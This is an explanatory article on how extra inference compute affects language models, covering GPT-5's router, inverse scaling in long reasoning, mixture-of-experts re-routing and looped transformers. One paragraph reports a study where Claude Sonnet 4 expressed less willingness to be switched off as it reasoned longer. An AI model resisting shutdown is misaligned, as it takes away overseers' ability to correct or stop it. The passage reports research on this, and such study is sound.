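OpenAI brought this kind of choice to a mass-market product when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower thinking model and a model router, a separate component that decided which of them would answer. (An expert router works inside a single model.) The model router based its choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether the request needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought, for example by writing "think hard about this". OpenAI said it kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of the models.

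The router broke down for part of launch day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. The weights of the fast and thinking models had not changed. Within a week, OpenAI gave users a menu with automatic, fast and thinking options. In December 2025 it turned off automatic switching for free users, who then got the fast model unless they selected the thinking one.

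The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the release, gives results for the separate models, mainly the main fast model and the main thinking model. OpenAI based its decision to apply stricter biological and chemical safeguards on the thinking model. Testing the models separately makes sense for dangerous abilities, since a determined user could select the thinking model or prompt the router to use it. But the results do not measure how well the routed product will perform for an ordinary user.

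Such a product has no single capability score. Suppose the fast model solves 40 questions out of 100, and the thinking model solves the same 40 plus 30 more. The router sends 30 questions to the thinking model. If it picks exactly the 30 where thinking helps, the product scores 70%. If it picks at random, the expected score is 49%, and if it picks only questions where thinking makes no difference, the score is 40%. The result also depends on how the user words the request, whether the user has reached a usage limit, and which version of the router is running. A test of the whole product measures one combination of these conditions, and the next update to the router can change the score even if both models stay the same.

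At the end of 2026, programmers who use the leading models usually set the effort level themselves, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Testers can report the setting, which makes their tests easier to repeat. However, a model can use very different amounts of compute on two questions at the same setting.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

At worst, extra thinking has usually only wasted compute, but it can also make a model's answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find out when this happens. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant probability statements and a question about how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer.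 When the distraction was code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The longer reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant details, as if the model had to use everything in the prompt.

OpenAI's o3, by contrast, was largely stable with the probability statements and improved with longer reasoning when the distraction was code. It did worse on trivial questions worded to resemble famous paradoxes, apparently because it applied the complicated solutions it had learned for the real paradoxes.

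In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely fixed this.

In some experiments, the researchers requested a particular number of tokens or changed the effort setting. In others, they collected five answers to the same question and ranked them by length. The second method often showed larger declines in accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes them, because a model may write more when it is already failing to solve the problem. On logic puzzles, for instance, the longest of the five answers were clearly less accurate, while changing the requested length gave mixed results. *What Characterizes Effective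 Reasoning?* (2025) also found that shorter reasoning went with higher accuracy in mathematics and science, and suggested that length might only be a sign of something else, such as failed steps that cause errors in the rest of the solution.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) also used the ranking method. When the prompt contained misleading material, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested. Without that material, longer answers did better on two of the four benchmarks (a question-answering test and a customer service simulation).

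In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each line and made them answer immediately. The models, mostly open ones that reason about images, often reached the right answer early and then switched to a wrong one. If each had stopped at its first right answer, average accuracy would have been nearly ten percentage points higher. R1-VL would have scored 70.8% instead of 58.5% on the MMStar benchmark.

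No real system could achieve that whole gain, because stopping at the right moment requires knowing the right answer. Checking after every line also gives the model many chances to be right by luck. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main explanation, since lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, but models lost a correct answer on 11% of those and 24% of open-answer questions. Stopping earlier removed a lot of unnecessary text, but models still abandoned correct answers.

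More often, extra reasoning adds nothing. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on questions that depend on knowing facts. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its higher effort settings, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained 3–5% on one benchmark between low and medium effort, and nothing more at high effort. Some models, including GPT-5 mini, gave more false answers when they reasoned for longer. If a model never learned a fact, it usually can't work it out by reasoning.

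There is good reason to doubt that long reasoning is harmful in general. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to cause trouble, and on standard arithmetic benchmarks they found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. Some problems also need long reasoning. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) sampled 128 answers to each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME competition, using a method called Delethink that let a model reason for up to 128,000 tokens. With very long reasoning, the model reliably solved several problems that it rarely solved with shorter reasoning, though it did not improve on others.

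Part of the harm may come from the way people make models think for longer. One simple technique adds the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to finish, which encourages it to reconsider. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with the length of reasoning, then becomes unstable as the model repeats itself, and suggests that repeated self-revision may be the main cause of the instability. This fits what Snell and colleagues saw when their model revised correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares several methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion weights. No method was best in every case, but performance rose steadily with the compute budget when the best method was used for each type of model.

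Training can also help. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for answering questions about sound whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with longer reasoning, peaking at 77.1% with 35 to 40 tokens. Those are short chains of reasoning, so the result may not carry over to models that reason for thousands of tokens. It suggests that at least some inverse scaling results from how a model is trained, but fixing it this way means changing the weights.

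Inverse scaling doesn't reduce the best result a model can achieve, because a user can choose a shorter setting. But a tester who runs only the highest or only the lowest setting could underestimate the model. Reasoning length can also affect tests of a model's behaviour. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers expressing willingness fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed little or no clear change. Sonnet 4 often added that it was unsure whether its stated preference was real, so its answers are weak evidence about what it would do, but better evidence that a safety test result at one reasoning length may not hold at another.

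## Choosing other experts inside a frozen model

The GPT-5 router chose between whole models, whereas the router inside a mixture-of-experts model picks a few experts for every token in every layer that has them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight of them per token. Each layer therefore allows about 1.4 trillion combinations, all using the same amount of compute. If the router often picks a poor combination, better routing could bring out abilities the model already has.

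### Top-k routing and the experts it leaves out

At each layer, a list of numbers x represents the token. The router multiplies x by a small matrix of learned weights W and adds a learned constant b for each expert, which gives every expert a score:

s = Wx + b

It keeps the k experts with the highest scores (the set S) and turns their scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of expert i is

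g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), summing over the experts j in S

and the layer's output h is the weighted sum of what those experts produce:

h = Σ g_i E_i(x), summing over the experts i in S

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and k is 2. The first two experts run, with shares of 73% and 27%. The third scores only 0.1 less than the second but contributes nothing, because the model never computes its output.

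For the same reason, training teaches the router very little about the experts it leaves out. After each prediction, the training algorithm works out how the error C would change if each score rose slightly. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, derive this slope. For an expert j in S it is

∂C/∂s_j = g_j × ∇C · (E_j(x) − h)

where ∇C is the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to increase the error. If moving the output towards expert j would reduce the error, training raises that expert's score. For an expert outside S, the slope is exactly zero. In the example, training can change the 73–27 split, but it has no way to discover that the third expert would have done better than the second.

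An expert's score can still change because of other tokens that do use it. Developers also add a load-balancing rule that discourages the router from sending most tokens to a few experts, so rarely used experts get more training. But the rule depends only on the router's scores and how often each expert runs, so it provides no information about which expert would have helped with a particular token.

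### Borrowing routes from similar questions

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *C3PO*, looked for better routes with the help of similar questions that the model had already answered correctly. For each test question, a separate embedding model, which measures how alike two texts are, finds the three closest matches in a reference set of questions with known answers. The method starts from the router's own expert weights, ω, and adjusts them in ten small steps to reduce the average error on those three questions:

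L(ω) = Σ K(x_i, x) ℓ(f(x_i, ω), y_i) / Σ K(x_i, x)

Here f(x_i, ω) is the model's answer to reference question x_i using route ω, y_i is the right answer, and ℓ measures the error. K gives more weight to reference questions closer to the test question x. The model then answers the test question with the adjusted route. Its learned weights don't change, and the adjustment applies only to that question.

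The search covers only a small part of the model. In OLMoE, which has 16 layers with 64 experts each, Li and colleagues adjusted only the 20 highest-scoring experts in each of the last five layers, and only for the last token of the text, which left 100 numbers to adjust. Adjusting more experts brought no further gain, and adjusting all 16 layers gave a lower average score (77.7%) than adjusting the last five (79.2%).

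These are the average scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense:

| | OLMoE | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Similar solved questions added to the prompt | 73.7% | 69.5% |
| C3PO | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Oracle | 85.2% | 80.8% |

The oracle is the same kind of search, except that it adjusts the route towards the right answer to the test question itself. The paper describes C3PO as capturing around 93% of the oracle's performance, which is 79.2 divided by 85.2. By that measure, however, the unchanged OLMoE already captures 82%. A more useful figure is the share of the gap that C3PO closed:

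- OLMoE: (79.2 − 69.9) / (85.2 − 69.9) = 9.3 / 15.3, or about 61%
- DeepSeekMoE: (74.4 − 66.4) / (80.8 − 66.4) = 8.0 / 14.4, or about 56%

The oracle's score also overstates how much better a router could be, because the oracle uses the correct answer to choose a route. If two routes guess independently at random on questions with two options, an oracle that picks the better route each time will score 75% on average, although neither route contains any knowledge. Some of the oracle's gain probably comes from routes that lead the model to the right option by chance on one question and would not help on others.

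C3PO doesn't use the test answers, but it relies on reference sets of 2,000 to 16,000 labelled questions for each type of task. Putting similar solved questions in the prompt (in-context learning) raised the two models' scores by 3.8 and 3.1 points, about 40% of C3PO's gain, without changing the router. C3PO also depends on how well the reference questions are matched to the test question. With the weakest of five embedding models, OLMoE's average rose by little more than one point. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same six benchmarks they used for their main result, which may have inflated that result somewhat.

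OLMoE's average rose with the number of search steps, from 74.2% after three to 76.9% after five and 79.2% after ten, and it stayed there with 50. The new route takes no more compute to run than the old one, but the search for it takes a lot. On a coding benchmark, *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured C3PO at 5.6 times the compute of an ordinary answer.

Su and colleagues also found much smaller benefits. They gave C3PO 100 reference examples for each of five benchmarks, mostly in programming and mathematics. OLMoE's average rose by 0.8 points, while the averages of two other models fell by 1.9 and 2.8. In *Routing by Analogy*, Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) also tested C3PO on OLMoE. The model gained 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Li and colleagues had reported a gain of 7.7. It gained 0.1 points on medical exam questions and lost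 3.0 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Both papers propose rival methods and used much smaller reference sets than Li and colleagues did, so they are not exact replications. Their results still suggest that a gain of eight or nine points depends on having thousands of well-matched questions with answers.

Before the test, Lyu and colleagues' own method runs the model over reference text, then finds and stores a slightly better route for each token. For each token in the test, it looks up the most similar stored token and blends that token's route with the router's choice, relying more on the stored route when the match is closer. This raised average scores across six benchmarks by 0.6 to 0.7 points for OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference data, which changes the model's weights, did about as well on OLMoE and GPT-OSS-20B and much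 better on Qwen3, where it added 3.5 points.

### Thirty-three routes for one token

Yoon and colleagues tested the router's choices more directly. They took solutions to hard mathematics problems in which Qwen3-30B-A3B had reached the right answer. At each token, they compared the router's standard route through the final layer with 32 alternatives of the same size. They created each alternative by adding random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-ranked experts and taking the new top eight. They then measured the probability the model gave to the solution's next token with each of the 33 routes.

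They sorted the tokens by the average probability across the 32 alternatives:

| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard route was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
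| Gap in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

The route hardly matters on most tokens, but it matters a great deal on fragile ones, where the standard route was almost never the best. The pattern also appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, with gaps of 12 to 25 points on fragile tokens. Lyu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their method gained 6.3 points on the third of medical questions where OLMoE was least certain and lost 1.1 points on the third where it was most certain.

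The figure of 0.8% makes the router look worse than it is. A route picked at random would be the best of 33 about 3% of the time, but the standard route was among the ten best on 37% of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. This is probably because the alternatives are random variations on the standard route, which puts it in the middle of the group, where it is seldom the best or the worst.

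The 20-point gap is biased upward, because the best of many routes will look good even if no route is better in general. Suppose all 33 routes are equally good overall, and their probabilities on any one token vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 33 values will then be about 21 points above the average, almost the same as the gap in the table. Yoon and colleagues did not report this spread, so the calculation shows only that a gap of this size could appear even if a better router would have had no reason to choose any one route over the others.

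Using the next token as the measure of success has a related problem. Many uncertain points in a solution are choices between equally good wordings, such as "so" and "therefore". If the solution happened to continue with "so", a route that makes "so" more likely counts as better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the original token was a lucky choice.

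A stronger test is whether a router can learn to find the better routes without knowing the next token. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the final layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's weights, on about 2,000 correct solutions. For each difficult token, the training favoured the experts in the best sampled route over those the router had picked. They then gave the retrained Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B 160 attempts at each of 90 competition problems. For most limits on the number of attempts, the retrained models solved a slightly larger share of the problems than the originals. The researchers describe the improvements as small and treat them as evidence of some misrouting rather than as a useful method.

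Retraining the router also didn't close the gap between its routes and the best ones. On the same solutions, it chose the best route for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average gap grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points. A simple router therefore seems unable to achieve most of the apparent possible improvement, either because it can't learn the pattern or because there is no pattern to learn. The update also changed learned weights, so even its small gain doesn't count as a gain without retraining.

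Redesigning the router before training has brought modest gains too. In *Beyond Magnitude*, Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026) trained models whose router compares each token with a running average of recent tokens. Their average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 0.7 to 1.8 points higher than with standard top-k routing.

### Switching on more experts

A simpler method keeps the router's ranking of experts but runs more of them, which takes more compute per token. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic MoE*, found that running more experts soon stops helping. They added 32 small experts per layer to Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, and trained it with two of them active. The average score on nine benchmarks was 47.9% with two experts, 48.1% with four and 47.6% with six.

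The researchers call this an "inference-time scaling wall" and attribute it to experts that have not learned to work together. Two active experts form one pair, but six form 15, and most of those pairs rarely ran together in training. Scores fell further the more the pairings at run time differed from those in training. C3PO also creates unfamiliar combinations, but it checks them against questions with known answers, whereas raising k only adds the next-ranked experts.

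To fix this, Gu and colleagues changed the training. For each token, they drew the usual number of experts at random from a larger pool of high-ranking ones, so that many more pairs got practice at no extra cost per token. They also rewarded the router for ranking the experts more decisively. The table compares this elastic training with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 50,000 examples, for three models that their developers had built as mixtures of experts:

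| | Ordinary: half the experts | Ordinary: usual number | Ordinary: double | Elastic: usual number | Elastic: double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 35.3% | 41.4% | 41.1% | 42.0% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 47.2% | 51.1% | 50.9% | 52.8% | 54.2% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 71.8% | 72.9% |

With ordinary training, doubling the number of experts lowered the score slightly, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, so the extra compute brought no benefit. With elastic training, doubling it raised the score by 1.2 to 1.4 points. In the Llama 2 model, the score kept rising up to six experts, three times the number used in training. After elastic training, users can change the number of experts without changing the weights, much as developers can train a looped model to repeat its layers a variable number of times.

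*Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) reports the same weakness in released models. The MMLU scores of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and dots.llm1 rose very little with extra experts and fell a lot with fewer. The researchers then took a 20-billion-weight model trained with one expert per layer and trained it on another 80 billion tokens, using a random number of experts between one and six in each layer. The resulting model averaged 54.6% on seven benchmarks with one expert, 56.1% with two and 56.7% with four or six.

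A version trained only with six experts scored 57.0% with six but 45.4% with one. The varied training therefore made the model much more flexible without raising its best score. Most of the benefit of extra experts came from the second one, and experts beyond the fourth added almost nothing.

### Rerouting during generation

C3PO needs questions with known answers, which are often not available for a new task. Su and colleagues developed a method that uses only the text in front of the model. It adds a small correction δ to the router's scores in each layer and adjusts δ so that the model gets better at predicting the text so far:

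L(δ) = −Σ log p(next token | text so far, δ)

The method first adjusts δ in five steps on the prompt. The model then writes 128 tokens with the corrected routes, and the method adjusts δ again on the longer text. This cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The idea is that experts good at predicting the first half of a program will probably be useful for the second half. If the model makes a mistake, the method also adapts the routing to text that contains it, which could be a drawback.

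Average scores on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics and general knowledge rose by 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 2.6 for OLMoE and 1.9 for Qwen1.5-MoE. The gains depended heavily on which layers the method changed. The full version makes larger changes in layers where the router's choices are more decisive. When Su and colleagues changed all layers equally, or only the last five as in C3PO, DeepSeek-V2-Lite did slightly worse than with no rerouting.

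Rerouting used about four times the compute of an ordinary answer and took nearly twice as long. Three separate attempts used slightly less compute than rerouting and raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's average to 54.9%, compared with 53.6% for rerouting. The scoring favoured separate attempts, because a programming problem counted as solved if any of the three was right. Combining the two methods gave 57.1%, about two points more than separate attempts alone.

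Su and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length, using two sets of 30 competition problems. With a majority vote among eight attempts, rerouting raised the score from 76.7% to 83.3% on the 2025 set (two more problems) and from 70% to 80% on the 2024 set (three more). The share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts did not rise on either set, so rerouting seems to have made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

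Whether this counts as leaving the weights frozen is debatable. The method fits the strict definition, because the stored weights never change and the correction, δ, disappears when the conversation ends. But adding δ to the scores has the same effect as changing b, the learned constant in the router's formula, and the method finds δ with the same kind of algorithm that trains a model. This makes it closer to training than a longer chain of thought is.

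### What strictly frozen weights still allow

The clearest gain on frozen weights comes from choosing some experts at random instead of searching for a better route. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* that a router usually clearly favours its first few experts and barely distinguishes among the rest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they kept the top five experts for each token and drew the other three at random from those ranked sixth to 32nd. The model's approach then varies more across repeated attempts at a problem. The method needs no labelled questions or adjustment steps, and it changed the model's speed by less than 1%.

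On GPQA, the share of questions with at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose from 85.4% to 91.9%. GPQA questions have four options, so lucky guesses account for part of both figures. When a second model chose one of the 32 answers, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 62.6%. Across four models and five benchmarks, accuracy measured this way rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also chose 13 competition problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B had failed in all 32 ordinary attempts. With random lower-ranked experts, the model solved four of them in 32 new attempts. It might also have solved some in another 32 ordinary attempts, since the researchers chose problems it had failed before. A fairer comparison is with attempts at a high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random. The model solved one of the problems that way.

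A user without labelled data can therefore expect re-routing to add about two to four points, judging by small open models, and needs extra compute for either repeated adjustment or many attempts. C3PO is the exception, with gains of eight or nine points, but other researchers have not reproduced them with smaller reference sets. None of these gains appeared suddenly at a particular amount of compute, but all of them are available immediately.

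None of these papers shows a comparable gain on a frontier model. The largest model whose score rose with re-routing had 80 billion weights (3 billion active per token), less than an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's total. Larger models might gain less because their routers are better, or they might gain more because their experts have more unused ability. Results from the small models do not show which is more likely.

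Customers of a closed model can't change its expert routing, so only the developer could exploit any hidden gain or test for it. Anyone who downloads an open model can change its routing, but they can also fine-tune it. In Lyu and colleagues' test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuning gained almost five times as many points as borrowed routes did, using the same labelled data. So for open models, a safety test that allows for fine-tuning probably matters more than one that allows only for different routes.

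## Running a model's layers more times

A looped model sends a token through the same layers repeatedly before predicting the next token. This changes how many layers the token passes through, whereas re-routing changes which experts run inside a layer.

In their survey *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) describe the basic design with three functions. P turns the text x into a hidden state h(0), the numbers that represent each token inside the model. F is the block of shared layers, and G turns the final state into a prediction:

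h(0) = P(x)

h(r+1) = F(h(r)), repeated until r reaches R

prediction = G(h(R))

R is the number of loops. If F has four layers and R is 32, each token passes through 128 layers, but the model stores the weights of only four.

The idea predates today's language models. In 2016 Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time, which lets a network learn how many steps to spend on each input. The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied one layer repeatedly and used Graves's method to stop at different depths for different tokens. ALBERT, from 2019, also reused its layers, but only to save memory, and it always ran them a fixed number of times.

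In current looped models, a developer can fix the number of loops, a user can choose it for a whole run, or the model can set it for each token. The model does this either with a trained component or by stopping once further loops no longer change its prediction.

### Huginn and Ouro

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights and was trained on about 800 billion tokens. The model has two layers, then four that run in a loop, then two more. During training, the researchers chose the number of passes through the loop at random, with an average of 32, so that the model would work at many depths.

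The cost per token follows from the 2N rule, except that the looped weights count once per loop:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (weights used once + R × weights in the loop)

Huginn has about 1.5 billion weights in the loop and 2 billion outside it. The table combines that estimate with scores from one frozen version of the model. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a short text, and MMLU is the broad knowledge test mentioned earlier. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

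| Loops | FLOP per token | Output tokens per second | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 billion | – | 29.3% | 23.6% |
| 8 | 28 billion | 726 | 58.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 52 billion | 380 | 64.7% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 100 billion | 201 | 65.2% | 31.4% |

Huginn's score on HellaSwag had nearly levelled off by 16 loops, while its score on MMLU stayed at chance up to eight loops and then began to rise. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, it scored 0% with one loop and 34.8% with 32.

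Strictly speaking, these are gains without retraining, but they are measured from an artificially low starting point. The formula that Geiping and colleagues used to draw loop counts for training almost never gives a single loop, so one loop is well outside the range the model was trained on. A better comparison is with a twin model that the researchers trained to run its layers once. After 180 billion training tokens each, the twin scored 1.8% on GSM8K and Huginn scored 9.0% with 32 loops. Looping did help, though Huginn had also used far more training compute on those tokens.

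One apparent jump in Huginn's results is probably a presentation error. In Geiping and colleagues' main table, the HellaSwag score rises from 48.7% at 16 loops to 65.2% at 32. But Le and colleagues report 64.7% at 16 loops, and Geiping and colleagues themselves write that eight loops are enough to get near the peak. The table's lower rows probably use a different scoring rule.

The plateau also depends on the prompt. On a set of difficult science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. A tester who found the plateau using a prompt without examples would set the number of loops too low for prompts that include them.

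Huginn can also stop looping early without extra training. Geiping and colleagues compared its predictions after successive loops and had it move on to the next token once two consecutive predictions were nearly identical. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than questions about high-school mathematics. On a conversation benchmark scored out of ten, early stopping lowered the score only from 5.63 to 5.56.

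Ouro has a trained component for this decision. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They started with eight loops, but training became unstable, and after 3 trillion tokens they cut the number to four. An exit gate estimates after each loop t the probability λ(t) of stopping there. The chance of having stopped by loop n is

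1 − (1 − λ(1)) × (1 − λ(2)) × … × (1 − λ(n))

and the model stops when this passes a threshold that the user sets. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the running total is 20%, 60% and 84%. A threshold of 50% stops the model after two loops, and a threshold of 80% after three. To train the gate, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and measured how much each extra loop improved the prediction of each token. In the released code, however, the threshold only selects which loop's prediction to use. The software still runs all four loops, as Le and colleagues note, so stopping early saves nothing.

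With four loops, the smaller Ouro, which has 1.4 billion weights, scored 82.4% on MATH-500. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with nearly three times as many weights, scored 59.6%. On MMLU, Ouro scored lower, at 67.4% against 73.2%. The two models had different training data, so looping may not fully explain either gap. With four loops, Ouro uses less memory than Qwen3-4B but more computation, about 11 billion FLOP per token compared with 8 billion.

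### More loops than in training

Huginn's scores at 32 loops show what a model can do within the range of loops it was trained on. They are not evidence that it would keep improving beyond that range. Even a test at 64 loops would not be clearly outside the range, since about one training step in twenty used more than 64.

In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller Ouro model on five mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 64.5% with two loops, 67.4% with four and 55.1% with eight. The model had finished training with four loops, and doubling that number lowered its score by 12 points, even though the first part of its training had used eight.

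The researchers explain the fall by treating the loop as a system that feeds its output back into itself. Ideally, the hidden state settles at a fixed point h*, where F(h*) = h*, so more loops change nothing. Whether it settles depends on what each loop does to a small disturbance. A disturbance that halves with each loop shrinks to less than half a per cent of its original size after eight loops, while one that grows by 20% per loop more than quadruples. For the state to settle, the spectral radius of the loop's Jacobian (the largest factor by which a loop stretches small changes in the long run) has to be below 1.

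Yang and colleagues trained tiny looped models on four-digit addition to see how looping can fail. In one common arrangement of the layers, the hidden state kept growing until the output layer could no longer use it. In another, the hidden state settled at a value that gave wrong answers. Drawing the number of loops at random during training delayed failure considerably but did not remove its cause.

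A proposed remedy, STARS, combines random loop counts with a penalty on the spectral radius. After fine-tuning with STARS, Ouro averaged 74.2% with four loops and 65.6% with eight, compared with 70.5% and 53.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics. STARS about halved the drop in score from four loops to eight, but the model still did worse with eight, and the method changes the weights.

There is some evidence that models can gain from running more loops than they were trained with. Le and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model was trained with eight loops on puzzles of up to 12 reasoning steps. When it ran for more than eight loops, it solved some puzzles that needed more than 12 steps. None of these studies shows the same gain for a general language model on ordinary benchmarks.

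### What one more loop is worth

Repeating a layer costs as much computation as running a new one. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much of a new layer's benefit the repetition provides. They trained 116 small models with one, two, four or eight loops, keeping the number of layers each token passed through the same. They then fitted the formula

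L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the model's average error in predicting text, D the number of training tokens, r the number of loops, N_rec the number of weights inside the loop and N_once the number outside it. The other letters are constants. If φ were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one, and if it were 0, repeating a layer would add nothing. The best fit was φ = 0.46. With four loops, the looped weights are therefore worth 4^0.46 = 1.9 times their number, but they take four times as much computation. A looped model with 410 million weights predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

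A model that reuses its layers can solve problems better than an ordinary model while predicting text less well. In a 2025 experiment by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues, which Le and colleagues discuss, one model ran a block of 12 layers twice and another ran 24 different layers once. Both trained on 250 billion tokens and used about the same computation per token. The looped model averaged 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for the ordinary one, but its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was worse, at 7.90 against 7.40.

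Zhu and colleagues offer a likely explanation. In their controlled tests, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per weight, but looped models were better at combining facts. A looped model has fewer weights for the same computation, so it stores less knowledge, and much of predicting ordinary text depends on such knowledge.

The five-point advantage in mathematics did not hold at the other block sizes tested, though. Saunshi and colleagues also tried blocks of eight, six and four layers, repeated until each token had passed through 24 layers. The eight-layer version scored 0.9 points lower than the ordinary model, the six-layer version 0.5 higher and the four-layer version 4.5 lower.

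LoopCoder-v2, a programming model with 7 billion weights, shows a much larger effect in both directions. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, trained four versions on 18 trillion tokens each. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, they scored as follows:

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.0% | 64.4% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 38.0% | 46.5% | 36.9% | 34.3% |

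Each column in this table is a separately trained model, so the 21-point gain from the second loop is not a gain without retraining. The fall after two loops is also partly due to an unusual design. To save time, LoopCoder-v2 runs several loops at once, so each token receives the previous loop's state from the token before it instead of its own. The researchers estimate that this mismatch does about the same damage at every loop, while the benefit of each added loop shrinks quickly after the second. Ordinary looped models don't have this mismatch, so their performance need not peak at two loops.

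Some of the waste comes from looping every token equally. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* starts from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, and trains it further in the style of Ouro or Huginn. In the Ouro version, a second loop made almost no difference to 52% of tokens, worsened the prediction for 22%, and improved it for about a quarter. Both looped versions gained accuracy faster than the ordinary model as they wrote longer answers, but at equal compute they still scored lower.

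The paper's own method, TaH2, trains a small decider along with the model to continue only where another loop should help. These are average scores on ten benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and tool use:

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | FLOP per token, relative to ordinary | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 37.7% |
| Ouro style, four loops | 3.75 | 36.4% |
| TaH2 without the decider, four loops | 3.97 | 40.3% |
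| TaH2, up to two loops | 1.21 | 40.6% |
| TaH2, up to eight loops | 2.37 | 42.5% |

With at most two loops, TaH2 scored about the same as the version that ran four loops on every token, while using less than a third of the computation per token. On competition problems, it gained 2.7 points for each doubling of compute, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model. As with LoopCoder-v2, each row of the table comes from a different set of weights.

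### Skipping and repeating layers in ordinary models

Most models don't loop their layers. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) turned three ordinary models, each with about a billion weights, into looped ones by removing some layers, looping others and continuing the training. The converted models did better at mathematics than the originals did after the same amount of further training. Converting a model takes much less compute than training a looped one from scratch, but it still requires retraining.

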